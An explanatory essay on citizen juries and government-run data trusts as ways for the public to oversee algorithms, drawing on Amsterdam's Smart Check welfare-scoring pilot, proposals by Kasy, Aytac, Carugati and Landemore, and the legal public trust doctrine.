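# Citizen juries and government-run data trusts as public oversight of algorithms

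## What a citizen jury and a data trust are

Citizen juries and government-run data trusts are two proposals for giving the public a say over algorithmic systems. An algorithmic system is software that scores, ranks or decides about people or content, together with the rules and staff around it. A citizen jury is a small group of residents, usually 12 to 24, chosen by lottery to hear witnesses on a question, deliberate for several days and reach conclusions. In a data trust, trustees manage data, or rights over data, for the benefit of other people. The trustee of a government-run data trust is a state, a city or a public body created by its own law. Citizen juries date from 1971 and at first had nothing to do with software, while data trusts entered government policy only in 2017.

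### A welfare application in Amsterdam

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check, a program to score applications for social assistance and flag those likely to contain serious errors. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the program and reported on it in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half of the city's investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, and officials hoped to bother fewer people. They also knew that an algorithm for child care benefits had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

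Smart Check used 15 characteristics of an applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its scoring rule was based on which characteristics had gone together with errors in 3,400 past investigations. A flag did not itself deny anyone money. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city said that after a flag, one employee would check it, a second would investigate and a third would decide. The city concluded that no automated decision-making took place. That is true only in a narrow sense, because the term "automated decision" also covers a decision by an official who relies on a program's output, and because a flag could expose an applicant to requests for bank records or an unannounced home visit.

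Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, a proposal written for the Council of Europe, divide the life of such a system into stages, from planning and problem formulation through data and model training to use, monitoring and withdrawal. For outsiders who want to intervene, this comes down to five points:

- whether to use a system at all
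- its objective, the measurable quantity that its developers want it to maximise or minimise
- the data that go into it
- monitoring once it runs
- appeals by the people it affects

Outsiders tried most of these in Amsterdam. The Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and advocates, tried the most basic one. In March 2022 it told the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate. The city continued. Elected councillors heard of the live pilot only in the month it was due to start, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the city council was "being informed" rather than asked.

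The program's objective got less public attention, although setting it involved two major choices. Developers set the program to predict what past investigators would have found, and they defined fairness as an equal burden of wrongful investigations across demographic groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness, some of them incompatible, so the city could not settle that choice by calculation. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested a different aim, which was to find people who are entitled to assistance but never apply.

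The Participation Council had some success in changing the data. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, developers removed potentially discriminatory variables after the council objected to the use of year of birth. The data still included the 3,400 old investigations, with any prejudices the investigators had brought to them.

Monitoring found that the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality. The team corrected for this, but in the pilot, on nearly 1,600 real applications, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. The journalists also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not checked. Accounts of the system's performance conflict. The journalists reported that Smart Check flagged more people than intended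 and picked cases no better than caseworkers did. The city reported that it appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias test was inconclusive. Any lay body overseeing such a system would need someone who could resolve this kind of disagreement.

Appeals come after the harm and deal with one person at a time. In 1984 a Dutch single mother, Albine Grumböck, won in court after the welfare office cut her benefits based on a neighbour's spying. Such a ruling can restore a payment, but an applicant who never learns why an investigation began has little to contest.

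Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped Smart Check in November 2023, about twenty months after the Participation Council had called for this. The city says citizen participation played a crucial role. Participation did change Smart Check's variables, but the power to stop the project always lay with an elected government. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

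### How a citizen jury runs

The members of the Participation Council had a stake in welfare and sat on a standing committee. A citizen jury consists mostly of people with no special connection to the issue, who meet to consider one question and then disband.

The body that commissions the jury, usually a public authority, first sets the question, or "charge". Bryant and Hall (2017), in *Citizens Jury Literature Review*, caution that a broad charge yields only broad recommendations, while a narrow one can leave jurors feeling that they may not consider the wider context. The wording can also settle much of the outcome in advance. If Amsterdam had asked a jury which definition of fairness Smart Check should follow, the jurors would have had to step outside their charge to say that the city should not use Smart Check. *Citizens' Jury*, Involve's guide to the method, lists this top-down framing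 among the method's weaknesses.

Sortition is the choice of people for a public task by lottery. *Models of representative deliberative processes* (Česnulaitytė, 2020), a chapter of an OECD study, describes a two-stage version called the civic lottery. Organisers post perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 invitations to a random part of the population. They then hold a second draw among those who accept, and stratify it by reserving seats in proportion to the make-up of the population. If three in ten adults in a city are under 35, a jury of 20 keeps six seats for that age group and fills them by lot.

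Only a few traits can be matched in this way. Four age bands, two sexes and three levels of education make 24 combinations, which is the number of seats on a large classic jury. The lottery is also never fully random, because only volunteers enter the second draw. Organisers try to offset this by paying people (Involve gives £80 to £120 a day), and some also stratify by opinion. The organisers of a 2016 jury on fracking in Lancashire took account of whether people supported or opposed it.

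The jurors spend most of their time with witnesses. The Jefferson Center, the American organisation behind the method, uses some witnesses to give background and others to argue for a position, and requires all of them to leave ample time for questions. Whoever picks the witnesses has a good deal of influence, so organisers have looked for ways to share that choice. In Lancashire a panel of stakeholders agreed on the five witnesses. The Australian foundation newDemocracy begins by asking jurors what they need to know and whom they would trust to tell them, according to its *What is a Citizens' Jury?*

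In 2019, a health research centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, used citizen juries in Coventry and Manchester to find out how much people value an explanation of an automated decision if explaining it makes the system less accurate. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. Jurors spent the first two days learning about AI and the law, and then hearing two experts argue opposite sides. They spent the next two on four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, shortlisting job applicants, matching donated kidneys with patients, and choosing between a criminal charge and a rehabilitation programme for a minor offence. On the last day they drew general conclusions. The Jefferson Center lists the recruitment as random selection, but the jurors were recruited through radio, newspaper and job advertisements, which is quite different from a civic lottery.

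Trained facilitators run the sessions and keep a few confident people from taking over. The final deliberation is normally private so that jurors can speak without outside pressure. They decide by consensus or vote. newDemocracy recommends requiring 80% support, which means eight dissenters on a jury of 36 can block a recommendation, and it allows minority views in the report. The jurors present their findings in public on the last day, and a written report follows two to three weeks later, according to Involve.

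The commissioning body must carry out the jury's verdict if it promised to treat it as binding, but may ignore an advisory one. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Citizens' jury* guidance (2025) falls between the two, requiring the commissioning body to follow the recommendations or explain why it will not.

Many juries are shorter than their designers intended. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* sets a minimum of four full days in person for informed recommendations. Bryant and Hall cite a review of 66 juries on health policy, two thirds of which lasted the equivalent of one or two days. They also cite a two-day jury on Scottish wind farms that had only about eight hours for witnesses and deliberation, excluding breaks and introductions. Money is one reason. Involve puts the cost of two days at £15,000 to £20,000. For comparison, Amsterdam estimated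 that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check.

### Where the jury comes from and what it is not

Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, devised the citizen jury in 1971 while writing a doctoral dissertation on social ethics. He wanted a process that would bring more reason and empathy to public discussion of policies and candidates. In 1974 he founded the Jefferson Center, later the Center for New Democratic Processes, to refine it. Peter Dienel, a sociologist in Wuppertal, had invented a nearly identical process, the "planning cell", three months before Crosby. According to newDemocracy, the two men did not hear of each other until 1985.

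Scholars group juries, planning cells and similar bodies under the name "mini-publics". The citizens' assembly is generally considered the most elaborate of them. In the OECD's collection of cases, assemblies averaged 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings, while juries averaged 34 members and 4.1 days. The jury average is above the classic 12 to 24 members because Canadian and Australian organisers prefer bigger groups. The labels are unreliable, however. British organisers have started calling juries "assemblies", probably because the word "jury" had a poor reputation there, and Česnulaitytė reclassified five self-described assemblies as juries.

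Citizen jurors study the subject and question witnesses before writing their own answer, whereas in a focus group a researcher gathers and interprets the views that people already have.

Like a trial jury, a citizen jury is made up of randomly chosen laypeople who hear competing evidence before reaching a decision. But it considers an issue rather than a defendant, and its members are volunteers, as Kyle Bozentko and co-authors point out in newDemocracy's *The wisdom of small crowds*. A city council can also usually disregard a citizen jury's recommendations, whereas a court must act on a criminal jury's acquittal.

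### From the legal trust to the data trust

An ordinary trust separates control of an asset from its benefits. A settlor hands over the asset, or rights in it, under a charter that states the purpose, a trustee manages it, and a beneficiary receives the benefit. Suppose a woman places a house in trust for her grandson. The trustee can rent out the house but must use the rent for the grandson's benefit, and would breach the trust by selling the house cheaply to the trustee's own brother. The obligation to act loyally and carefully in another's interest is called a fiduciary duty, and courts enforce it.

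Element AI's *Towards data governance that empowers the public* (2019) explains how a trust might work for data. People would pool their rights over their personal data, and a trustee would exercise those rights for all of them under a charter, going to court if necessary. Lawyers disagree about whether data or data rights can be held in trust. The legal scholar Aziz Huq instead bases his proposal for a government-run trust on the public trust doctrine, the common-law rule that the state holds resources such as navigable waters for the public and may not simply give them away.

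Many arrangements called "data trusts" have no trustee in this sense. Element AI found no common definition and noted that people tend to describe a data trust by the problem they want it to solve. In *Emerging models of data governance in the age of datafication* (2020), Micheli, Ponti and colleagues reviewed articles, policy reports and project websites, mainly European, and sorted what they found into four models. They present these as ideal types, and a real project may mix them.

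In a data-sharing pool, companies and public bodies exchange data under contract. For example, the traffic app Waze gives cities live traffic data and gets information about road closures in return. Some people call the standard contracts for such pools data trusts, but the people the data describe have no say in them.

A data cooperative belongs to its members, who pool their data and decide together how others may use it. MIDATA and Salus Coop do this with health data for research. Micheli and colleagues group Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence's "bottom-up data trust" with data cooperatives. In such a trust, professional trustees bargain with companies on behalf of people who have chosen to join and can leave for another trust. This is the main model for an independent data trust, whose trustees are outside government. Data cooperatives remain few and small.

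A public data trust puts a public body in charge of data about its citizens, including data that companies hold. Barcelona has moved in this direction with contract clauses that oblige suppliers to give the city any data of public value. Micheli and colleagues say that the public body acts as trustee, but the arrangement they describe rests largely on citizens' confidence that it will keep their data safe and use it well. That confidence is weaker protection than a fiduciary duty, which a beneficiary can enforce in court. They also found that citizens' role was mostly to receive better services, and that companies took part only voluntarily because no law obliged them to hand over data.

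Personal data sovereignty, the remaining model, leaves control with the individual. Services such as Digi.me let people store their own data and choose who may see it, and the European right to move one's data between services helps them do this. Only a small group of people use such services, and most people have neither the time nor the knowledge to manage their data this way.

Governments became interested in data trusts mainly as a way to increase data sharing, and their reasons had little to do with public control. In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti published a review for the British government on how to grow the country's AI industry. They recommended data trusts as a fair and safe way for organisations to share data. In 2018 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, announced three pilots with government partners, on illegal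 wildlife trade, food waste and municipal services. Canada's government, the OECD, the G20 and an expert group of the European Union all took up the idea in May and June 2019, again mostly to encourage data sharing. The Canadian proposal would have let organisations process de-identified data without consent if a data trust managed it. Such a trust could supply more data to systems like Smart Check without giving welfare applicants any influence over them.

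The idea of the data trust as a check on power comes from writers such as Delacroix and Lawrence. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, counts their bottom-up trusts among the institutions that communities run for themselves, between the market and the state. A government-run data trust is a state institution, and much of the argument over data trusts is about whether the state should run them.

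### Four positions

Supporters of citizen juries want randomly selected residents to decide the goals of an algorithmic system, or whether a public body may use it at all. Supporters of government-run data trusts want a public body to hold rights over residents' data and set the terms on which anyone, including companies, may use it. Supporters of independent data trusts want people to choose their own trustees from outside government, who would owe loyalty to those people even against the state. Defenders of ordinary regulation think regulators, courts and elected bodies already have the authority to control automated decisions, and that reformers should strengthen them before creating new institutions.

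## The case for juries that decide what algorithms aim at

Developers and officials in Amsterdam chose what Smart Check should predict and how its mistakes should fall on different groups. Maximilian Kasy, an economist at the University of Oxford, thinks choices like these are the main thing at stake in AI and that the people they affect should have a say in them. He made the argument in a book, *The Means of Prediction* (2025), and *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) gives a shorter version.

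### Kasy's argument

Kasy defines an AI system as one that takes in data and chooses actions to maximise a measurable objective. It usually does this by making predictions. Developers give a program past cases with known outcomes, the program finds which characteristics go with which outcomes, and it then applies the pattern to new cases. A social media company predicts which posts a user will click on and puts those at the top. An employer predicts which job applicants are likely to join a union and rejects them. Language models also fit the definition, though less neatly. Developers train them first to predict the next word and then to give answers that human raters approve of. Kasy thinks the owner's values enter most openly at this second stage.

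The definition leaves out some software that people might well want a jury to review. A welfare office can write a points system by hand, giving ten points for a recent change of address and five for a missing document, without ever stating what quantity the points should maximise. Somebody still chose the points, but jurors would first have to work out what that person was trying to achieve.

The second premise is that people want different things from the same system. Kasy says it usually misses the point to treat an algorithm's harm as an engineering failure, as critics often do when, for example, a social media feed maximizes quick clicks at the expense of lasting engagement. The tool that screens out likely union members causes harm when it works as intended, and a more accurate version would cause more. An earlier paper, *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024), adds that anyone who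 judges whether a system is good for society has to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses. Choosing those weights is a political matter that better engineering cannot settle.

This argument seems right about union screening but only half right about Smart Check. The Participation Council objected to the aim when it objected to scoring every applicant. But nobody had wanted the bias that appeared in the pilot, and a jury would still have faced it even if it had settled the objective perfectly.

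Kasy's third premise is that whoever controls the inputs chooses the objective. The inputs are data, computing power, expertise and energy, which he calls the means of prediction. For the largest models they are very expensive, and researchers have measured why. In 2022 a team at Google DeepMind fitted a formula to the prediction error L of language models that have N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learn from D words or word fragments:

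L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

A and B are constants, and E is the error that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. Improvement is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the part of the error that comes from limited data takes about 12 times as much data, since 12^0.28 is roughly 2. A company that wants to lead therefore has to outspend its rivals. Kasy says that OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by February 2026 and that non-commercial groups can no longer compete.

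That explains a good deal about chatbots and social media, but much less about government. Amsterdam built Smart Check from its own past investigations, at a cost many organisations could have afforded. The city chose the objective because it runs the welfare office, and it would have had that power even if data and computing had been free. When public bodies automate decisions, control over the objective comes mainly from legal authority. Scarce inputs matter most where a public body buys its software from a company that has them.

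Kasy concludes from these premises that the people affected by AI decisions should have a say over the objective. People don't ask for a public vote on what soap manufacturers aim at, because a customer who dislikes one soap can buy another, but Kasy gives several reasons why markets do not work this way for AI. A platform that predicts what each customer would pay can set individual prices and keep the whole benefit of the exchange. A feed that promotes inflammatory political posts can damage public debate for everyone. Police forces do not sell their predictions to the people they target, so those people cannot switch to another provider. He also does not think individual rights over data can solve these problems, because a model trained on other people's data can still make predictions about someone who withheld their own.

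These arguments support democratic control in general more than they support juries. Elected governments are democratic too, and Kasy objects only briefly that voting in a national election every four years gives people too little voice over particular systems. He suggests two alternatives. One is sortition, in which a randomly selected group of stakeholders meets regularly, learns about the matter and decides. The other is liquid democracy, in which everyone may vote on an issue or hand their vote to another person, who may pass it on again. He finds both appealing and does not choose between them.

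### Reviewing a policing tool before use

Kasy was more specific in a *New York Times* essay of 2 November 2025, which the social media account remixtures quotes at length. He wants companies and public agencies to disclose what their algorithms maximise, such as ad clicks or total deportations, much as companies have to publish their accounts. Representative, randomly chosen assemblies would then deliberate and decide on appropriate goals. Workers might do this for the AI used in their own firm, and a civic assembly might review the objectives of predictive policing tools before agencies deploy them.

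Predictive policing shows why juries should consider what an algorithm aims at. These tools use past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Developers cannot observe crime directly, so they have to predict something that appears in police records, such as arrests. But the number of arrests in a district depends on how many officers patrol it as well as how many people break the law there. A tool that predicts arrests can therefore keep sending officers to the districts they already patrol most. Jurors could ask, without reading any code, whether the tool should predict arrests, burglaries that residents report, or something else, and whether the police should use it at all.

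To be useful, a review before deployment must also come early enough for the agency to change the objective without throwing away finished work. Amsterdam's councillors heard of the Smart Check pilot too late for that.

Kasy thinks lay people can handle such a review because the objective is much simpler than the mathematics. According to his book, the various learning methods give roughly the same predictions for a given task, and most social problems lie in the decision that someone has handed to the algorithm. But jurors would also need evidence from tests, because the objective alone doesn't show how a system will behave. It is also unclear whether their verdict would be binding. In the passages that remixtures quotes, Kasy writes both of people who "help decide" the goals, which could leave the final say with a police chief, and of an assembly that decides them.

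### What a jury could decide about a fraud score

Suppose a program gives every benefit claim a probability p of being fraudulent, and the welfare office stops payment on all claims above some threshold. The office can make two kinds of mistake. It can stop an honest claim, at a cost C_FP (FP for "false positive"), or it can pay a fraudulent one, at a cost C_FN ("false negative"). If it stops a claim, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the claim is honest with probability 1 − p. If it pays, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Stopping is the cheaper option when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

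p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

So the threshold depends only on how the two harms compare. Statistics can help describe what happens to a family that goes a month without money, but someone still has to say how bad that is compared with losing the same sum to fraud.

Now take 1,000 claims, and assume that the program's probabilities are accurate.

| Claims | Probability of fraud | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims |
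|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 45 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 40 |
| 850 | 0.04 | 34 | 816 |

If the jury considers both mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The office stops the 150 claims in the top two rows, of which 45 are honest, and misses 34 frauds. If the jury considers a wrongful stop four times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The office then stops only the 50 claims in the top row, of which 5 are honest, and misses 94 frauds. Raising the threshold spares 40 honest claimants and lets 60 more frauds through, although the program and its data are the same.

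The jurors would not have to agree on a precise ratio. With these claims, the result changes only when the threshold passes 0.6, where a wrongful stop counts as one and a half times as bad as a missed fraud, and again at 0.9, where it counts as nine times as bad. A ratio of two and a ratio of eight therefore give the same result. The jurors could leave the formula to the staff and argue about whether sparing 40 honest people is worth missing 60 frauds.

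The jury could also question what the office does with a high score. A phone call does an honest claimant much less harm than a stopped payment. If a needless call is only a tenth as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold for calling falls to about 0.09, so the office could reasonably call some people whose payments it should not stop.

Real cases are more complicated. Smart Check learned from past investigators' findings, so a score of 0.6 from a similar program would at best mean a 60% chance that investigators like those would report a problem. A wrongful stop also harms someone without savings more than someone with them, and a single ratio doesn't reflect that difference. The totals also don't show who the 45 honest claimants are. Jurors who asked for a breakdown by nationality or sex might find that one group bore most of the mistakes, and they would then also have to choose among competing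 definitions of fairness.

### Aytac's boards for large platforms

Kasy says little about why a lottery would be better than an election. Ugur Aytac, a political theorist at Utrecht University, defends the lottery at length for the algorithms that sort and recommend content on the largest social networks and search engines. Aytac's *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* proposes Citizen Boards of Governance to control those algorithms.

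He starts from a principle he expects most democratic theorists to accept: no political, social or economic elite should control how public opinion forms. A few technology companies have a good deal of that control. In 2017, Facebook and Google supplied about 70% of the visits that news websites received from elsewhere. A year earlier, Facebook began ranking posts from friends and family above those from publishers, which made news outlets much less visible.

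Aytac would object even if nobody could show that the rankings were biased. A platform that shows people more of what they already like gives popular opinions most of the attention and leaves minorities fewer chances to persuade anyone, even though it may look neutral. A platform that boosts unfamiliar opinions treats people equally in another sense. He thinks that a handful of executives now choose between these ideas of equality, and that citizens should choose instead.

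Algorithms follow users' clicks, but Aytac argues that those clicks don't necessarily show which rules users would want, because people often support rules that go against their own habits. A smoker may favour a smoking ban, for example. Board members who spend hours on a personalised feed might still decide, as policymakers, that feeds should be less personalised. This is also the best answer to the claim that maximising engagement is democratic because it gives people what they want.

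He rejects the market remedies because he wants to keep a large shared forum. Breaking up the companies would divide the audience that makes a platform valuable for public debate, and private owners would still run the pieces. Letting users buy their own ranking algorithms would spread power more widely, but people might then share little public space.

He objects to state regulation because politicians have too much to gain from deciding what voters see. He compares it to letting a defendant pick the jury for his own trial. He is also wary of electing representatives of workers and users to run the platforms, because winning elections takes money and organisation, which elites have more of. Lobbying cannot affect who is chosen by lottery, and jury members who cannot seek re-election have no political career to protect.

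Each big company would have a board of 51 citizens in each country, chosen by stratified lottery and well paid. Members would serve for three years, far longer than the few days of a citizen jury. New members would replace a third of the board every year, so that they could learn from experienced colleagues and rely less on experts. Each of the country's ten biggest parties would appoint one specialist, in a field such as software engineering, law or ethics, to train and advise the members.

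Under Aytac's plan, the boards could inspect a company's decisions about its algorithms, freeze an algorithm already in use, veto a new one or commission a replacement. For a replacement, members would specify effects they could later observe, choose a university, a research institute or a unit of the company to write the software, and supervise the work. The company would have a legal duty to cooperate. The boards would have to justify their decisions at public hearings. Courts could check whether a decision concerned democratic communication and whether it respected free speech and discrimination law, but they could not rule on whether it was good for democracy.

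Experts could still steer the members by presenting value judgements as technical facts. Aytac's safeguard is the adversarial proceeding, a hearing where opposing experts challenge each other before the board. An engineer might say that a recommendation algorithm aims only at accuracy, so the low visibility of some group's posts is a purely technical matter. The board could call another expert to dispute this. It would also have to hold such a hearing whenever it set its agenda for a new term, and campaign groups that gathered enough signatures could send speakers.

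The argument for the lottery covers only how members are chosen. A company that cannot influence the draw can still court the 51 members for three years once their names are known. Aytac relies on procurement rules, open hearings and journalists to limit this. The boards would also depend on the state more than his case against regulation suggests. Legislators would have to create them, parties would choose their advisers and public money would pay for part of their projects. A government that disliked a board's decisions could cut its funds or abolish it.

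### Carugati's council and Landemore's global assembly

Federica Carugati, who studies political institutions, had proposed something similar for algorithms in general. Carugati (2020) wrote *A Council of Citizens Should Regulate Algorithms*, an article for *Wired*, in response to a report in which OpenAI recommended external bodies to audit the social effects of algorithmic decisions but did not specify what those bodies should look like. Her reasoning, which is close to Kasy's, is that an algorithm optimises for a given outcome, while public policy consists of trade-offs that benefit some groups and make others worse off, so many different people need to be heard. She defended citizen councils again in a book with Margaret Levi. Aytac counts that proposal as a forerunner of his own and notes that it is brief.

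Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants randomly chosen citizens to consider a much larger question, which is how fast companies should develop the most capable AI systems. She has argued for sortition in AI governance since *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). In September 2026 she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, applied the idea to the pace of development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

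By then many people inside the industry wanted the option of going slower. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that such agreement changes little by itself, because each company fears its rivals will carry on, and the United States and China fear the same of each other.

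They describe the situation as a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each side, racing ahead is worth 3 whatever the other side does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If one side believes its rival will slow down with probability q, its expected value from slowing down is 4q, so it should do so only if q is above 0.75. These numbers are invented, but they show why reassurance could work without a world authority to force anyone. It would not work in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice even against a rival who is certain to slow down.

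The argument therefore depends on which game the two governments are playing. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead, because the race might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks this danger is small, or that the lead would be permanent, would see a prisoner's dilemma and ignore any reassurance.

In their account, reassurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which would help with verification. But the companies engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival has little reason to trust the result. An assembly independent of companies and governments might be a better witness, but its members could not inspect a model themselves and would still need evaluators they had reason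 to trust.

An assembly is also slow, which is a problem when the issue before it moves quickly. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that citizens agree in advance on limits to what officials may do in an emergency. An assembly could review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately.

A month before the essay on pace, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a plan for deciding what AI is for. It has three stages:

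- a consultation through chatbots, which already reach hundreds of millions of people and could help to produce a first draft within months
- live online discussions among participants, with AI facilitators
- local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, whose results would go to a global citizens' assembly

The United Nations would convene the global assembly, which could approve, change or replace the earlier drafts. Landemore admits that the first stage might reach an unrepresentative public, and that the models summarising the answers tend to reflect a narrower range of values than humanity's. No court could enforce the final text. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but which campaigners and other states can cite against them. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research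 or chip supply arrangements.

Landemore's own examples show how easily a company can consult the public and stop there. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways of gathering public views on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it led to nothing close to what the company's reach would allow. That year Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and in some areas its answers were less biased than those of the standard model. Yet a small internal team wrote the new principles that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself.

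### How the four proposals differ

| Proposal | What citizens decide | Who takes part | Force of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasy | The objectives of AI systems, for example in workplaces and policing | A representative random selection of the people affected | A say over objectives, with the legal force left open |
| Aytac | How large platforms sort and recommend content | 51 citizens per company, in each country, for three years | Binding, with limited review by courts |
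| Carugati | Trade-offs between social groups in the use of algorithms | A council of citizens | Regulation, in outline only |
| Landemore | The pace of frontier AI | A global assembly independent of companies and governments | Reassurance to rivals, without coercion |

Of these proposals, Kasy's most directly covers a decision like Amsterdam's, and only Aytac's sets out powers in detail, but the two are hard to combine. Aytac defends the legitimacy of his unelected boards on the grounds that they would take power from private companies, which voters do not control anyway, and leave the existing powers of elected bodies alone. A jury with the right to overrule Amsterdam on Smart Check would take power from a city government that answers to an elected council, so its supporters would need another reason why 20 residents chosen by lottery should prevail over councillors whom the whole city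 can vote out.

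## The case for a data trust run by government

A government-run data trust would leave decisions with institutions that voters already control, rather than with a jury chosen by lottery. Its supporters still have to explain why data needs a public trustee when many people already have rights over their own data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, lets people withhold data about themselves, demand its deletion or share it in return for a service. Kasy calls such individual rights "toothless" against the harms of AI.

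### Why one person's refusal changes little

Kasy's example is a health insurer that learns to predict a disease from publicly available facts about people. To find the pattern, it needs medical records from some of them. Suppose it promises those people differential privacy, a guarantee that nobody can tell from the results whether a particular person's record was in the data. If M is the procedure that produces the results, and D and D′ are datasets that differ in one person's record, then for any set S of possible results:

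P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

If the designers set ε to 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. Each patient can reasonably agree to share, since one more record hardly affects what the insurer learns. But the insurer still learns the pattern and can refuse cover to everyone who fits it, including people who never shared anything. Economists call this a data externality, an effect of some people's data on others who had no say.

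One person's refusal to share data has little effect on an algorithm. In a simple statistical estimate, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. If one of 100,000 patients withdraws, the error grows by about 0.0005%, compared with about 41% if half of them withdraw. If an applicant in Amsterdam had got the city to delete the file on an old investigation, Smart Check would have lost one of its 3,400 cases and scored the next application much as before.

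Sharing data sometimes harms particular people other than the person who shares it. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) cite the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen's example of someone who shares genetic data and so reveals what diseases their relatives may have. They add that a person who threatens to withhold data from an AI developer has no bargaining power, because a few data points make no real difference to the model.

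Kasy also argues for a trust because people often can't realistically refuse to give up their data. They stay on a social network because their friends are there, so the company can demand data as a condition of use. He thinks companies create much of this dependence themselves by preventing users of different networks from connecting, which telephone companies do not do. A law requiring networks to connect would therefore deal with that problem without a data trust.

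The externality is harder to get around. Data from some people can be used to make predictions about others, so someone has to decide for the whole group. That doesn't have to be a trustee, since a legislature could forbid insurers to use such predictions. But government does have an advantage over a trust that people choose to join, because a law can cover everyone in a territory, including those who would never sign up. Even then, a model trained on data from Chicago can make predictions about people in Detroit, who have no vote in Chicago.

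### The lakefront case

In *The Public Trust in Data* (2021), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, proposes that American states and cities hold their residents' personal data under the public trust doctrine. He traces the doctrine to Roman law, which treated the air, running water, the sea and its shores as common to all. English judges adopted it, and American courts used it early on to keep rivers and oyster beds open to the public.

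The leading American public trust case began in 1869, when the Illinois legislature gave the Illinois Central Railroad more than 1,000 acres of land under Lake Michigan, including Chicago's entire outer harbour. The bill originally granted the land to the city, but legislators changed the recipient to the railroad before passing it. Four years later the legislature took the land back, and in 1892 the Supreme Court upheld the repeal by four votes to three.

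Justice Stephen Field wrote for the majority that Illinois owned the lake bed but held it in trust so that people could sail, trade and fish there. The state could grant parcels for wharves and piers, or parcels whose loss did not substantially impair the public's interest in the rest. It could not give up control of a whole harbour, and it could revoke any grant that did so. Field admitted he knew of no earlier case in which a court had struck down such a grant.

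The doctrine thus restrains the state as well as private companies. After the law professor Joseph Sax revived interest in it in 1970, environmental lawyers tried to apply it to many other resources, and state courts have extended it to beaches, groundwater and the air. Courts differ in how closely they examine government decisions. Some check only that a law clearly authorises a new use of trust property, while others take a "hard look" and require the government to show that it considered the effects and had good reasons. In 1983 the California Supreme Court told the state's water board to consider how diverting water to Los Angeles was affecting Mono Lake, and to protect the lake whenever feasible.

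### Why personal data might belong with harbours

Huq sees several similarities between personal data and a harbour. Many people create the data together, by using a service or moving around a city. One record is rarely worth much, but the data becomes valuable when a company combines millions of records. Like a harbour, a large collection of data lasts a long time and could benefit a broad public or a few firms.

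Huq also argues that nobody owns the data yet. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the names and numbers in a telephone directory were facts, which copyright does not protect. Huq concludes that companies could not object that a trust had taken their property without compensation. That conclusion seems too strong, because he also says that trade secrets work as property in practice, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that the constitutional rule on compensation can cover them. A company that keeps its users' location histories secret could at least argue that it is owed compensation.

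Data differs from a harbour in that companies pay for the apps and sensors that collect it, whereas nature made the lake. Huq replies that commerce made the lake bed valuable too, since land under water is worth far more near a big city than elsewhere.

The other difference is that data does not run out. A railroad that fills in a harbour leaves less water for ships, but any number of companies can use the same records at once. Huq answers that exhaustion has never been the courts' only reason for protecting assets. They also worry that purely private use will spoil something the public ought to enjoy. With data, he says, private use threatens the resource less than the social conditions around it, such as equality and a healthy democracy.

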